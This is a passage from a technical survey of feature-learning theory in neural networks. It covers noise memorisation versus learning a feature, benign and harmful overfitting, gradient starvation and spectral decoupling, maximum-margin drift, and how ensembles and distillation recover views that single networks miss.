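Depth can also weaken the initial correlation. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) studies a target with K layers, each with its own hidden direction and an information exponent of 1. The first-order signal for one layer contains the overlaps of the other K − 1, which all start near 1/√d. Bruna proves that, from a favourable start, SGD gets out of this early phase, when the overlaps are small, with about d^(K−1) examples. A method based on matrix decomposition needs slightly more than d^(K/2), with K/2 rounded up.

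Gradient descent that reuses the same training set can do better than one pass over fresh examples. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that the search takes at most about log d steps when k* = 2, the activation is a slightly modified quadratic, and there are enough examples per input dimension. This matches the logarithmic time that exponential growth from a tiny overlap would take.

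The number of examples needed depends on the method. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) divide the hidden directions into easy ones, which full-batch gradient descent begins to learn within a fixed number of steps, and hard ones, which it does not. If the target treats two hidden components symmetrically, their sum is typically easy and their difference hard. To learn a hard direction, the network must first reach a point where the loss curves downwards along it, and they calculate how many examples this takes. For the target (u·x)² and a single neuron, they predict a threshold of about 6 examples per input dimension, whereas the best known algorithm needs only 0.5. Simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions agree with the prediction. Starting the neuron from a good estimate of u, rather than at random, reduced the required number of examples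 by a factor of about five. The curvature calculation is rigorous, but the argument linking it to the later stages of training is heuristic. If the link holds, training for longer will not make the network learn a hard direction when there are too few examples.

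## Signal-to-noise ratio and memorised noise

As a filter's overlap with a feature grows, so do its overlaps with the noise patches of the training examples. If the overlap with an example's noise patch becomes large first, the network fits the example by memorising its noise, and the example then adds little to the learning of its feature. Which overlap becomes large first depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio a/s and on the number of examples that share the feature.

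### Why noise patches are easy to memorise

In the model of Cao and colleagues, each entry of a noise patch has standard deviation s/√d. When d is large, the patch's norm hardly varies between examples, so a single signal-to-noise ratio, a/s, applies to the whole training set.

The ratio compares whole patches, so it can make a feature seem harder to detect than it is. With a = 1, s = 5 and d = 10,000, the SNR is 0.2, but the noise in any one direction has a typical size of 0.05, a twentieth of the feature's norm. A classifier already aligned with the direction v would detect the feature easily, but gradient descent has to learn that direction while the noise patches also affect the filters' updates.

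Shen and colleagues describe two filters that both fit the training data. They use an activation that can be negative as well as positive, so one filter is enough for both classes. The first filter is a large multiple of the sum of all the views, and it classifies both old and new examples correctly. The second is a large multiple of

y_1·ξ_1 + y_2·ξ_2 + … + y_n·ξ_n

where ξ_i is the noise patch of training example i. The inner product of this sum with ξ_i is about y_i·s², plus interference from the other noise patches of about s²·√(n/d). With n = 100 and d = 10,000, the interference is a tenth of the main term, so the filter gives every training example the correct label. On a new example only the interference remains, and its sign is random. Each noise patch works like a serial number, and the filter stores the label that belongs to each one.

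The same network can represent both filters, so a bound on the test error that depends only on which functions the network can represent cannot explain which filter training will find. The proofs therefore have to analyse gradient descent itself.

### The signal and noise coefficients

The split of a trained filter into its starting value, the feature and the noise patches takes the form

w_{j,r} = w_{j,r}(0) + j·A·v/a + Σ_i B_i·ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

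Every filter has its own signal coefficient A and noise coefficients B_1, …, B_n, all starting at zero. Because of the scaling, A is the change in the filter's overlap with the feature patch of its own class, and B_i is approximately the change in its overlap with ξ_i. Substituting this form into the update rule gives

A ← A + (η/(nR)) · a² · Σ_i g_i · φ′(⟨w, y_i·a·v⟩)

B_i ← B_i ± (η/(nR)) · ‖ξ_i‖² · g_i · φ′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩)

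with a plus sign if example i belongs to the filter's class and a minus sign if it does not. The second line has only one term, but the noise can make up for this if s² is much larger than a².

All the terms in the first line are positive, so A never decreases. B_i also never decreases for an example of the filter's own class. For an example of the other class, B_i falls until the filter's response to ξ_i becomes negative. The slope of the activation is then zero, so the updates stop.

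The overlaps can move up and down because the noise patches are only nearly orthogonal, so a change in one coefficient also affects the other overlaps. This is one reason Cao and colleagues track the coefficients instead. The total of these cross-effects is at most of order n/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so it is negligible only if d is far above n².

### The two stages of the proof

The first stage is early training, when each coefficient follows the growth law. For a noise patch, the overlap starts near σ0·s instead of σ0·a, and the factor s²/n replaces a². Without constants, the times to reach order one are

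- 1/(a^q·σ0^(q−2)) for the feature
- n/(s^q·σ0^(q−2)) for a noise patch

The second time divided by the first is n·(a/s)^q, or n·SNR^q. The starting scale cancels out because it delays both by the same factor.

If n·SNR^q is large, then by the end of the first stage at least one filter in each class has a signal coefficient of order one, while every noise coefficient is still at most of order σ0·s.

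In the second stage the example weights fall. Each weight depends on the output of the whole network, so all the coefficients now affect one another. Cao and colleagues therefore compare the filters with a fixed target, the starting filters plus a large multiple of the feature. They show that each step brings the filters closer to this target as long as the training loss is above a chosen level ε. The distance cannot shrink forever, so the loss must reach ε after a further time of order at most R³/(η·ε·a²). The noise coefficients stay small throughout.

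### Benign and harmful overfitting

The two theorems of Cao and colleagues describe opposite outcomes with the same low training loss:

- If n·SNR^q is well above 1, the network learns the feature and does not memorise the noise. Its test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²).
- If n·SNR^q is well below 1, the network memorises every training example. The signal coefficients stay at most of order σ0·a, and the test loss remains at a constant level, however small ε is.

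They call the first outcome benign overfitting and the second harmful overfitting. The theorems do not cover a narrow band between the two, about as wide as the logarithmic factors. The word "overfitting" is a little misleading for the first case, because the network fits all the training data but memorises almost nothing.

Both theorems need a starting scale within certain limits. For q of 3 or more, and without logarithms, these are

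n/√d ≤ σ0·max(a, s) ≤ 1/(n·R^(2/(q−2)))

The lower limit has the same order as the leakage between noise patches. Below it, the leakage could outweigh the random starting overlaps. The upper limit keeps the early outputs near zero. The lower limit is below the upper one only if d is at least n⁴·R^(4/(q−2)), which is why the dimensions are so large. With 100 examples and 10 filters per class, d must be at least of order 10^12 for q = 3 and 10^10 for q = 4. The other conditions, which are milder, require n and R to exceed some power of log d and the learning rate to be at most of order 1/max(a², s²).

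### The cut-off for rare views

Shen and colleagues apply the same comparison to several views at once. Every view in their data has norm 1. Learning a view takes time 1/(p·σ0^(q−2)), while memorising an example's noise takes about n/(σ0^(q−2)·s^q), whichever view the example contains. Memorisation therefore comes first if p is below s^q/n.

For views of norm a, the cut-off becomes

p·n·(a/s)^q = n_k·SNR^q = 1

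This is Cao and colleagues' threshold with n replaced by n_k, the number of examples that carry the view. The view's share of the examples has no separate effect. Adding examples of a common view lowers the rare view's share and the network learns the rare view more slowly, but it also memorises each example more slowly, by the same factor.

For q = 3 and an SNR of 0.2, SNR³ is 0.008, so the network needs about 125 examples of a view to learn it. In a training set of 10,000 examples, a view that appears in 90% of them has n_k = 9,000 and n_k·SNR³ = 72, so the network learns it long before it could memorise those examples. A view that appears in 1% has n_k = 100 and n_k·SNR³ = 0.8, so the network memorises the 100 examples and misses the view. This calculation ignores constants and logarithms, and 0.8 is too close to 1 for the theorems to determine the outcome. A view with only ten examples,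 where n_k·SNR³ = 0.08, would be a clearer case.

The number of examples needed, 1/SNR^q, rises quickly as the feature gets fainter:

| SNR | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The trained filters are then roughly a sum of the common views and the noise patches from examples with rare views. Shen and colleagues prove that by the time every training example has reached a sizeable margin, the network still has not learned the rare views. It misclassifies about half of the new examples that contain them, no better than guessing. The proof does not rule out that the network learns them later, but they expect the gradients to stay small once it has fitted all the examples. In their analysis, data augmentation helps by raising n_k for the rare views.

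The theorem describes a limit that is far from any real data set. With the paper's example parameters, which include q = 3, n_k·SNR³ for the common view is (d^0.03)/2, which reaches 2 only when d is about 10^20.

### Linear models

A linear model has no such race, because its response to a patch does not affect how fast it learns from that patch. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a very simple linear classifier, the average of y times the patches over the training set. For a new example with a view of frequency p, the view contributes about p·a² to the output and the stored noise about s²/√(nd). The classifier has learned the view if

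p·√(nd)·SNR² > 1

For the training set of 10,000 examples with an SNR of 0.2, the 1% view passes this test once d is above 625. The theory for the nonlinear network assumes that d is far above n², which is 100 million here. At that dimension, the linear classifier would pick up any view that occurred, including views that the nonlinear network fails to learn because it memorises noise instead. Shen and colleagues conclude that nonlinear models can memorise noise at a higher SNR than linear ones. They chose this linear classifier to suit their data, but they report that the maximum-margin linear classifier, which gradient descent can find, does even better. Both linear classifiers still fail once the other patches contain enough traces of wrong-class features.

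### Ordinary ReLU networks

Kou and colleagues found that a two-layer network with the plain ReLU has a threshold like the linear one. In the notation used here, when n·d·SNR⁴ is large, the test error is close to the best possible, and when n·d·SNR⁴ is small, the error is at least 10 percentage points worse than that. Squaring the condition for the average classifier, with p = 1, gives the same quantity.

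The ReLU has slope 1 for every positive input, so a filter's overlap with the feature or the noise does not grow faster as it gets larger. The network learns the feature and memorises the noise at the same time, and the signal coefficient A stays at about SNR² times the sum of the noise coefficients. Once the network has fitted all the examples, that sum is of order n, so a filter's response to the feature is about n·SNR². The noise part of the filter is a sum of about n nearly orthogonal vectors, each of length about 1/s, so its length is about √n/s. Its response to the noise patch of a new example is about √(n/d). The feature dominates if n·SNR² is larger than √(n/d), or equivalently if n·d·SNR⁴ is above 1.

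Overfitting in this network is benign. One condition in the theorem amounts to n·SNR² being small, so the network fits the training data mostly through the noise patches. It also has to memorise some examples, because Kou and colleagues flip a small share of the training labels at random. Each flipped example pushes the signal coefficient the wrong way, but the correctly labelled majority outweighs them because the example weights stay within a constant factor of one another during training. If the network fits one example better than the others, that example's weight falls and the fit to the others catches up.

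The choice of activation can therefore reverse the outcome. With n = 100 examples, 10 filters per class, d = 10^12 and an SNR of 0.01, n·SNR³ is 0.0001, so a network with q = 3 memorises the noise and fails to learn the feature. With the ReLU, n·d·SNR⁴ is a million, so the network classifies new examples almost perfectly. These values satisfy the conditions of both theorems, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each theorem requires its own initialisation scale.

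The cut-off n_k·SNR^q may also apply to ordinary ReLU networks when all the layers are trained, as they are in practice. Kou and colleagues keep the second layer fixed. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, study the squared ReLU (q = 2), which they expect to behave like a ReLU network with both layers trained. In both cases, multiplying all the trained weights by a constant multiplies the output by the square of that constant. They prove that when n·SNR² is small, and under further conditions on the starting weights, ordinary gradient descent reduces the training loss as far as desired but leaves a test error of at least 24%. Their main result is that flipping random labels during training can prevent this high test error.

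### Labels that no linear model can predict

In *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) tested whether a ReLU network with a linear-type threshold offers much beyond a linear model, using data on which every linear classifier is right exactly half the time. The signal patch is u + w or −u − w for one class, and u − w or −u + w for the other. Reversing the sign of the whole input leaves the label unchanged, so any linear classifier that is right about an input is wrong about its negation.

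They prove that the ReLU network learns these data at the same threshold, n·d·SNR⁴ of order 1, where a is now the norm of the whole signal patch. The proof requires the cosine of the angle between u + w and u − w to be below 1/2. A second theorem allows the two directions to be much closer, but it requires a larger d and leaves a gap between the conditions for success and failure.

### Smaller dimensions and correlated inputs

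A weakness of these proofs is that they require high-dimensional data. Even the proofs for the ReLU need d to be at least of order n². Kou and colleagues do, however, drop the assumption that noise patches are exactly orthogonal to the feature.

Simulations suggest that the ReLU threshold also holds at smaller dimensions. Kou and colleagues trained a network on 20 examples, with a 10% chance of flipping each label. At an SNR of 0.5 and d = 100, only a quarter of n², the training loss approached zero and the test error fell to 10%, the lowest possible with such labels. Meng and colleagues varied d from 10 to 406 with 80 examples, for which n² is 6,400. When they plotted d against n·a⁴/σ_p⁴, where σ_p = s/√d is the standard deviation of one noise entry, a straight line separated high from low accuracy, as the theory predicts. These experiments used a single signal patch and the plain ReLU,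 so they do not test the cut-off for rare views.

The models also assume that the noise entries are independent, whereas neighbouring pixels or related genes vary together. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, analysed inputs whose d entries fall into a fixed number of clusters. Each cluster has a hidden value of +1 or −1, and every entry in it is a noisy copy of that value. The label can be any function of the hidden values. They train the two layers one after the other and prove that the number of examples needed is of order

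(log d)²/SNR²

when the SNR does not shrink as d grows. (They define SNR by squared norms, so the formula is translated.) Adding more entries of the same quality therefore makes learning hardly any harder.

A similar pattern appeared in real data. The dataset measured gene activity in about 12,000 blood cells, and a network was trained to recognise three types of cell from the d most variable genes. For a given number of training cells, accuracy was almost the same for every d from 200 upwards. The estimated SNR was about 0.5 on the scale used here.

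However, Cornacchia and Massoulié's theorem does not extend the rare-view cut-off. It assumes new examples at every step, so the same noise never recurs and memorising it cannot help the network. It also assumes that no cluster is much weaker than the others.

Other researchers have extended the analysis to different architectures. *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (2026) lists studies of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words, and of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. According to the paper, training in the benign cases commonly spreads the memorised noise over a very large number of directions, as in the ReLU network, so little of it affects any new example.

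## How a learned feature slows the others

When an example contains two views, the network can classify it by either one. Once the network has learned one view, the example has a large margin and a small weight in the gradient, so it contributes little to learning the other. Unlike competition with noise, this effect, called gradient starvation, can hold back a view that is neither small nor rare.

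### Origin of the term

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied a two-layer ReLU network on data in which every example of one class contains a feature v1 and a share p of them also contains a feature v2. Neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ of belonging to it. Under some conditions on the starting weights, they prove that an input containing only v2 then gets a probability of at most

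1/(1 + (δ/(1−δ))^p)

If v2 appears in 10% of examples and training stops at 99.99%, this is 72%. If v2 appears in 1%, it is 52%.

The proof compares how fast the two responses grow. All the examples push the network towards v1, but only a share p of them push it towards v2. Those examples also have smaller weights than the rest, because they contain both features. The response to v2 is therefore at most p times the response to v1. If all the examples had equal weights, the ratio would be exactly p, so the bound reflects only the lower frequency of v2. Starvation reduces the response further. A probability of 52% still gives the correct label, so the theorem describes a feature that the network has learned weakly by the time training stops.

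Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) extended the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. They work in the NTK model, where the network is a linear function of its weights, and their features are the main directions of variation in the gradients ∇f over the training set. Each feature has a strength κ, and the network's response z to it is a weighted sum of the examples' margins. They include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that training has a finite end point. For two features, each of which belongs mainly to its own group of examples but appears faintly in the other group, they prove that if κ1 is larger than κ2, then

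dz2/d(κ1²) < 0

where z2 is the final response to the weaker feature. Strengthening one feature lowers the final response to the other, although the other has not changed. The theorem compares the end points of different training runs, so it is not about speed. It also does not cover filters that change direction during training, as they do in the patch models.

They illustrate this with a two-layer ReLU network of 500 hidden units, trained to classify points in a plane. When no straight line separates the two classes, the network learns a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly lets a straight line separate the classes, with a margin of only 0.1. The network then relies on the horizontal coordinate and makes almost no use of the vertical one, and its boundary passes very close to the points. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation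 and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

Σ_i log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (c/2) · Σ_i f(X_i)²

The logistic loss pushes an example's margin m up with force g, and the penalty pushes it down with force c·m. For c = 0.01, the two forces balance at a margin of about 3.4. In the NTK model, every example ends at the margin where the forces balance, whichever features it contains, so a strong feature can no longer drive some margins far above the others.

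The method was tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with the task of telling blond hair from dark. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training set. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the worst group. A variant of spectral decoupling reached 91.6% on average and 83.2% on the worst group.

Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tuned the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training and reached 72.8% accuracy on the worst group, against 81.4% with spectral decoupling. That tuning used a validation set with group labels, and without those labels the figures fell to 57.5% and 70.3%. All four figures are averages over only two runs.

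### The argument step by step

In Allen-Zhu and Li's 80/10/10 data, 1,000 examples of class 1 include 800 with both views and 100 with each view alone. The argument that the network will miss a view has four premises:

1. The network learns one view first, say v1.
2. The 900 examples that contain v1 then have large margins and small weights.
3. Only the 100 examples without v1 still push the network strongly towards v2.
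4. These examples are too few to teach it v2 before it memorises their noise.

If learning v1 brings the examples that contain it to a margin of 5, the combined weight of the examples that push the network towards v2 falls from 450 to about 55, and 50 of that comes from the 100 examples without v1. v2 is still present in 90% of the examples, but the network now learns it about as slowly as a view that appears in 10%.

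Without noise, a push eight times weaker would only delay the learning of v2. But the 100 remaining examples keep their full weight, so the network continues to memorise their noise at the original speed. With q = 3, the network learns a view before memorising only if n_k·SNR³ is above about 1. At an SNR of 0.15, this quantity is 3.0 for 900 examples and 0.34 for 100, so starvation moves v2 below the threshold. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise attribute the memorisation in their model to the small number of examples left over.

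How far one view gets ahead depends on the activation. The two views here are equally strong, so a linear model that starts from zero learns them at the same speed, and neither keeps the other from being learned. With q above 2, a small random head start grows into a large one.

An example loses its weight only when the model classifies it correctly by a wide margin. At margin 1 the weight is still 0.27, so the 800 multi-view examples would push towards v2 with a combined weight of 215, four times that of the 100 examples without v1. Starvation is strong only if the response to v1 becomes large while the response to v2 is still small.

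The premise about examples without v1 holds only if the data contain such examples. In Tachet des Combes and colleagues' data, every example of that class contains v1, so the gradient towards learning v2 keeps shrinking as the response to v1 grows. Failing to learn v2 causes no errors on new data of the same kind, but it does if v2 later appears without v1.

Memorisation is the least certain step, because it depends on a signal-to-noise ratio that nobody knows for real photographs. When it happens, it also reduces the example weights. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) analyses transformers, the networks behind language models, in which later layers can memorise the training examples before the attention layers have learned which parts of the input matter. The gradient that reaches the attention layers is at most a multiple of the square root of the loss, so it tends to shrink as memorisation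 lowers the loss, although the multiple can also change during training. The paper uses this to explain grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted the training set. In that case, the attention layers still learn which parts of the input matter, but they learn it late.

### The maximum-margin objection

An obvious objection is that logistic example weights never reach zero. Soudry and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier can separate the training data, the gradient is nonzero at every finite set of weights, and gradient descent follows

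w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder

For almost all data sets, the remainder stays bounded. Here ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the 80/10/10 data without noise, the part of ŵ for class 1 is v1 + v2, because the only view in each single-view example must produce a response of 1. A linear model that learned v1 alone would therefore have to learn v2 eventually.

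The drift towards the maximum-margin direction ŵ is slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, roughly as 1/t. An early imbalance can remain in the weights forever, becoming small only relative to log t. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study a simple case where one feature always agrees with the label and a spurious one agrees in, for example, 90% of examples. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, but the first gradient steps increase the response to it. If both features have norm 1 and the loss is e^(−m), this response settles at ½·ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1, while the response to the reliable feature grows like log t. The ratio of the spurious response to the reliable one is about 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000.

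They found a similar effect in neural networks. They built image sets in which an added spurious feature agreed with the label exactly half the time, then duplicated the images where it agreed until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Copying an example does not change the maximum-margin classifier, but the networks still relied more on the spurious feature after training on the duplicated set. What the networks learned therefore depended on the path of training as well as on its theoretical limit.

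Larger steps can speed up the drift toward the maximum-margin solution. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) rescaled the gradient in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* so that the steps did not shrink with the loss. For a linear model with the exponential loss, the distance to that solution then falls roughly as (log t)/√t instead of 1/log t.

Reaching the maximum-margin classifier may not help, however, because a classifier that uses noise can have a shorter weight vector. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a reliable feature of norm 1, a spurious feature of norm 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on a test set where the spurious feature usually disagreed with the label. They prove that the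 maximum-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the reliable one if the spurious feature is large enough, few training examples contradict it, and there are enough noise coordinates.

Suppose there are 1,000 noise coordinates of variance 1 and only 10 exceptions. Longer training would then take the model towards the spurious feature and the memorised noise, because that solution has a shorter weight vector. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature needs a squared length of 1. One that uses the spurious feature needs a weight of 0.1 on it, which adds 0.01 to the squared length. This leaves the 10 exceptions with margin −1, and raising them to +1 through their noise adds about 10 × 2²/1,000, or 0.04, for a total of 0.05.

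Puli and colleagues use this example to reinterpret spectral decoupling. The penalty helps on their data even though the data violate an assumption behind Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem. They argue that it helps by evening out the margins. They prove that when there are fewer input dimensions than examples, only the reliable feature can give every example the same margin.

If a ReLU network without bias terms has fitted all its training examples, gradient descent with very small steps converges in direction to a stationary point of the margin problem. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves that this point may not be even a local optimum. Its counterexamples include two-layer fully connected ReLU networks, where this failure has a fixed positive probability from a random start, and networks with shared weights, such as convolutional ones.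 In one example with two hidden neurons, the weights of one grow without limit while those of the other never change. There is thus no general guarantee that a network that has missed a view will learn it later, even with unlimited training.

### Squared loss and early stopping

The squared loss, ½(1 − m)², has a finite target, so the drift at the end of training is different. If a linear model trained on the 80/10/10 data without noise has a response of 1 to v1 and 0 to v2, every example with v1 has zero error, and the push towards v2 is a ninth of what it would be if the model had learned neither view. As the response to v2 grows, the multi-view examples overshoot their target and push both responses down. The gap between the responses halves about every 7 units of time, and both converge to 0.53.

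Pezeshki and colleagues point out that with the squared loss, a linearised network learns along directions that do not affect one another. In this example, those directions are the sum and the difference of the two views, and the model learns the sum 17 times as fast as the difference. The squared loss therefore still delays learning each view separately, but the model catches up exponentially fast.

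A learned feature does not prevent memorisation. When many weight vectors fit the data exactly, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one, as Soudry and colleagues note, and that vector can fit an example partly through its noise patch.

Early stopping cannot make the network learn the missing view either. If training on the 80/10/10 data stops after the network has learned v1 but before it memorises the remaining examples, training accuracy is about 90% instead of 100%, and the network still has not learned v2. Stopping when the validation loss is lowest can also end training too soon. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saw the validation loss rise from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. By epoch 400, the training error was 0.07%, and the next 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by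 only 0.2 percentage points.

### Slow, missing or outweighed

When only one familiar feature in an example indicates the correct class, a network may misclassify the example for several reasons. It may be learning the feature slowly, so its response to the feature is positive and still growing. It may have memorised the examples from which it could have learned the feature, so its response stays near the starting value. Or it may have learned the feature but respond more strongly to another one that indicates the wrong class.

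Tachet des Combes and colleagues made dog photographs brighter and cat photographs darker, then trained a network on them. It scored 100% on new photographs with the same changes and 43.2% on unmodified ones. They concluded that learning brightness had kept the network from learning any other features. But unmodified photographs also vary in brightness, so the network may have learned something about the shapes of cats and dogs but given brightness more weight.

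Pezeshki and colleagues separated these possibilities better in an experiment with coloured digits. The label depended on the digit's shape, with 25% of labels flipped at random, and colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. When they removed the digits and left only the colours, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour feature. In the network trained with spectral decoupling, shape usually outweighed colour when both were present. The experiment shows that the penalty can change the balance between features, but they chose the settings using the test data, so the score is too optimistic for ordinary use.

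### Text and images

Starvation can also occur between whole types of input. In *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify linked items, such as products in an online shop, from text and images. Separate parts of the network processed the text and the images, but both parts shared one loss. The gradient reaching the image part is at most a constant times the difference between the predicted probability and the label. With two classes, the size of this difference is the example weight g. Once the text is enough to classify an item, the image part therefore receives little gradient from that item.

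On a set of grocery products, a classifier that used only text reached 86.6% accuracy, and one that used only images reached 73.4%. When Yan and colleagues corrupted the text input to a network trained on both, its macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts every class equally, fell from 81.2 to 12.4. When they trained the network with an additional loss for each part, it scored 40.3 with corrupted text, and its score with intact input hardly changed. Gradient measurements support their explanation. Under the shared loss, the gradient to the image part rose briefly and then faded, while the additional loss sustained it.

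The classifier trained only on images had a macro-F1 of 66.6, so the images contained far more information than the joint network could use in the corruption test. But some of the shortfall may be due to the text outweighing the images, because corrupted text can mislead a network that still relies on it. A method that rescales the gradients of the two parts during training did not help and scored 10.0.

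Other recent work on models trained with several types of input also distinguishes a delay in learning from a lasting failure. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) cites proofs that joint training can go through a phase in which the model learns from only some types of input, with bounds on how long the phase lasts. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), such a phase can leave a permanent bias that rescaling the gradients does not fully correct.

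Unequal gradients alone are not evidence of starvation. *Pareto LoRA* (2026) measured larger gradients from text than from images in most layers of a model that generates both, but text and images have separate losses in that model. Showing starvation would require evidence that the image gradients fall because the model has learned the text.

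## Random initialisation, ensembles and distillation

When two views of a class are about equally strong, the random starting weights decide which one a network learns. Two networks trained on the same examples can therefore miss different views. Allen-Zhu and Li use this to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks (an ensemble) improves accuracy, and why a single network trained to match that average can gain much of the same improvement.

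### How a small lead grows

Suppose that views v1 and v2 both have norm 1, both appear in 90% of the examples, and q = 3. The growth law is then z′ = 0.9·z², and its solution is

1/z(t) = 1/z(0) − 0.9·t

The reciprocals of the two overlaps fall at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If the overlaps start at 0.012 for v1 and 0.010 for v2, their reciprocals start at 83.3 and 100. When the overlap with v1 reaches 1, at about t = 91, the reciprocal for v2 is still 17.7, so its overlap is 0.057. The overlap with v1 was 20% larger than the overlap with v2 at the start and is now nearly 18 times as large.

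With the same starting overlaps, other powers of the activation give very different results:

| q | Overlap with v2 when v1 reaches 1 | Lead of v1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 1.002-fold |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.2-fold |
| 3 | 0.057 | 18-fold |
| 4 | 0.018 | 55-fold |

If the starting overlaps with v1 and v2 are nearly equal, the network may well learn both. For example, with q = 3 and starting overlaps of 0.0101 and 0.0100, the overlap with v2 is 0.5 when the overlap with v1 reaches 1. Such near ties are uncommon because the overlap that matters for each view is the largest among the class's R filters. With 100 filters, this maximum averages about 2.5·σ0, and the maxima for two views differ by about 0.5·σ0 on average, so a lead of 20% is typical.

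### The set of winning views

Allen-Zhu and Li turn this into a rule for predicting which view of each class the network will learn. Let M1 and M2 be the largest starting values of ⟨w, v1⟩ and ⟨w, v2⟩ among the class's filters. The strength S of a view is the average of Σ z^q over the multi-view examples of the class, where z is the view's coefficient in each of its patches. Then v1 wins if

M1·S1^(1/(q−2)) ≥ M2·S2^(1/(q−2))·(1 + 1/log²R)

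For a view of norm a that fills one patch, S is a^q. The rule therefore compares the learning times from the growth law, and the view with the shorter time wins if its lead is large enough. No class has more than one winner, and the share of classes without a winner tends to zero as the number of classes K grows. For large K, the winning set contains almost exactly K of the 2K views, and it is fixed before the first training step.

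The proof then follows training step by step and shows that if one view of a class is in the winning set, the filters' responses to the other view stay near their starting size until the end of training. Most filters learn nothing useful for their class, and only those that start close to the maximum for one of the views can learn anything useful. The number of such filters is at most a power of log K.

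A network can still learn a somewhat weaker view instead of the stronger one if its random initialisation favours the weaker view. If v1 has a 10% larger norm than v2 and q = 4, then v2 needs a starting overlap 21% larger than that of v1. With 100 filters, about one network in five starts this way. If v1 has twice the norm, v2 needs a starting overlap four times as large, which occurs in fewer than one network in a million.

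### The four theorems

All four theorems use the multi-view distribution with K classes, in which a fraction μ of examples are single-view. Every network in the table classifies all its training examples correctly.

| Network | Error on new data |
|---|---|
| One network trained on the true labels | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| The average of L such networks | at most 0.001μ |
| One network trained to match that average | at most 0.001μ |
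| One network trained further to match one other network | at most 0.26μ |

The theorems hold with high probability when K is large enough and the learning rate is small enough. The number of networks, L, needs to grow only as a power of log K. The bound for the network that imitates the average holds during at least 90% of the training steps. The last theorem also requires the two views of each class to be balanced.

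A single network's error is close to μ/2 whichever views it learns. It fails to learn one view of nearly every class, and half of the single-view examples in that class show only the missing view at full strength. Networks therefore differ in which examples they misclassify, but hardly at all in how many. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in real networks. The accuracy of their ResNets on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation below half a percentage point between random starts, but an ensemble averaging ten of them was three to five points more accurate.

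### Why averaging recovers the missing views

If two views are equally strong, a network fails to learn a given view with probability 1/2, and L separately trained networks all fail to learn it with probability 1/2^L. The error of their average is then about μ/2^L, as long as the average can use a view that only some of the networks have learned. That is μ/4 for two networks, μ/32 for five and just under μ/1000 for ten.

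Averaging the networks' outputs can often give the correct class even when only some networks have learned the view present in an example, because the others respond only weakly. Suppose three of ten networks have learned v2, and an example of class 1 contains only v2 and the usual trace of a class 2 feature, with weight 0.1. If responses are proportional to feature strengths, the average response is 0.3 for class 1 and at most 0.1 for class 2, so the average favours the correct class. In a majority vote, the other seven networks could outvote the three.

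Training the ten networks together, as one large network whose output is their sum, doesn't have this effect. In the two-layer model, the sum is a network with ten times as many filters, and the theorem for single networks holds for any R from a power of log K up to K. All the filters share example weights, so once some of them have learned v1, the multi-view examples stop pushing the others towards v2. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, ResNets trained jointly were about as accurate as single ones, or less accurate.

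An ensemble recovers only views that at least some of its networks learn. In the data of Shen and colleagues, a rare view competes with noise patches rather than with another view, and with high probability every network fits the noise instead. Averaging the networks then cannot recover the view, because none of them has learned it. Ensembles therefore help most when views have similar strength, and much less when a feature is weak.

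### What a soft label adds

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher, which can be a single network or an ensemble. The teacher's output is called a soft label because it assigns a probability to every class, for example 90% cat and 10% car. The true label is called a hard label because it names only one class. A network trained on hard labels can already classify every training example correctly, so it isn't obvious what soft labels could add.

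Allen-Zhu and Li's answer is that they record the faint traces of other classes. Suppose that class 1 is cars and class 2 is cats:

1. A photograph of a car contains v1 and v2 at full strength and v4 with weight 0.1, from the headlight that resembles a cat's eye.
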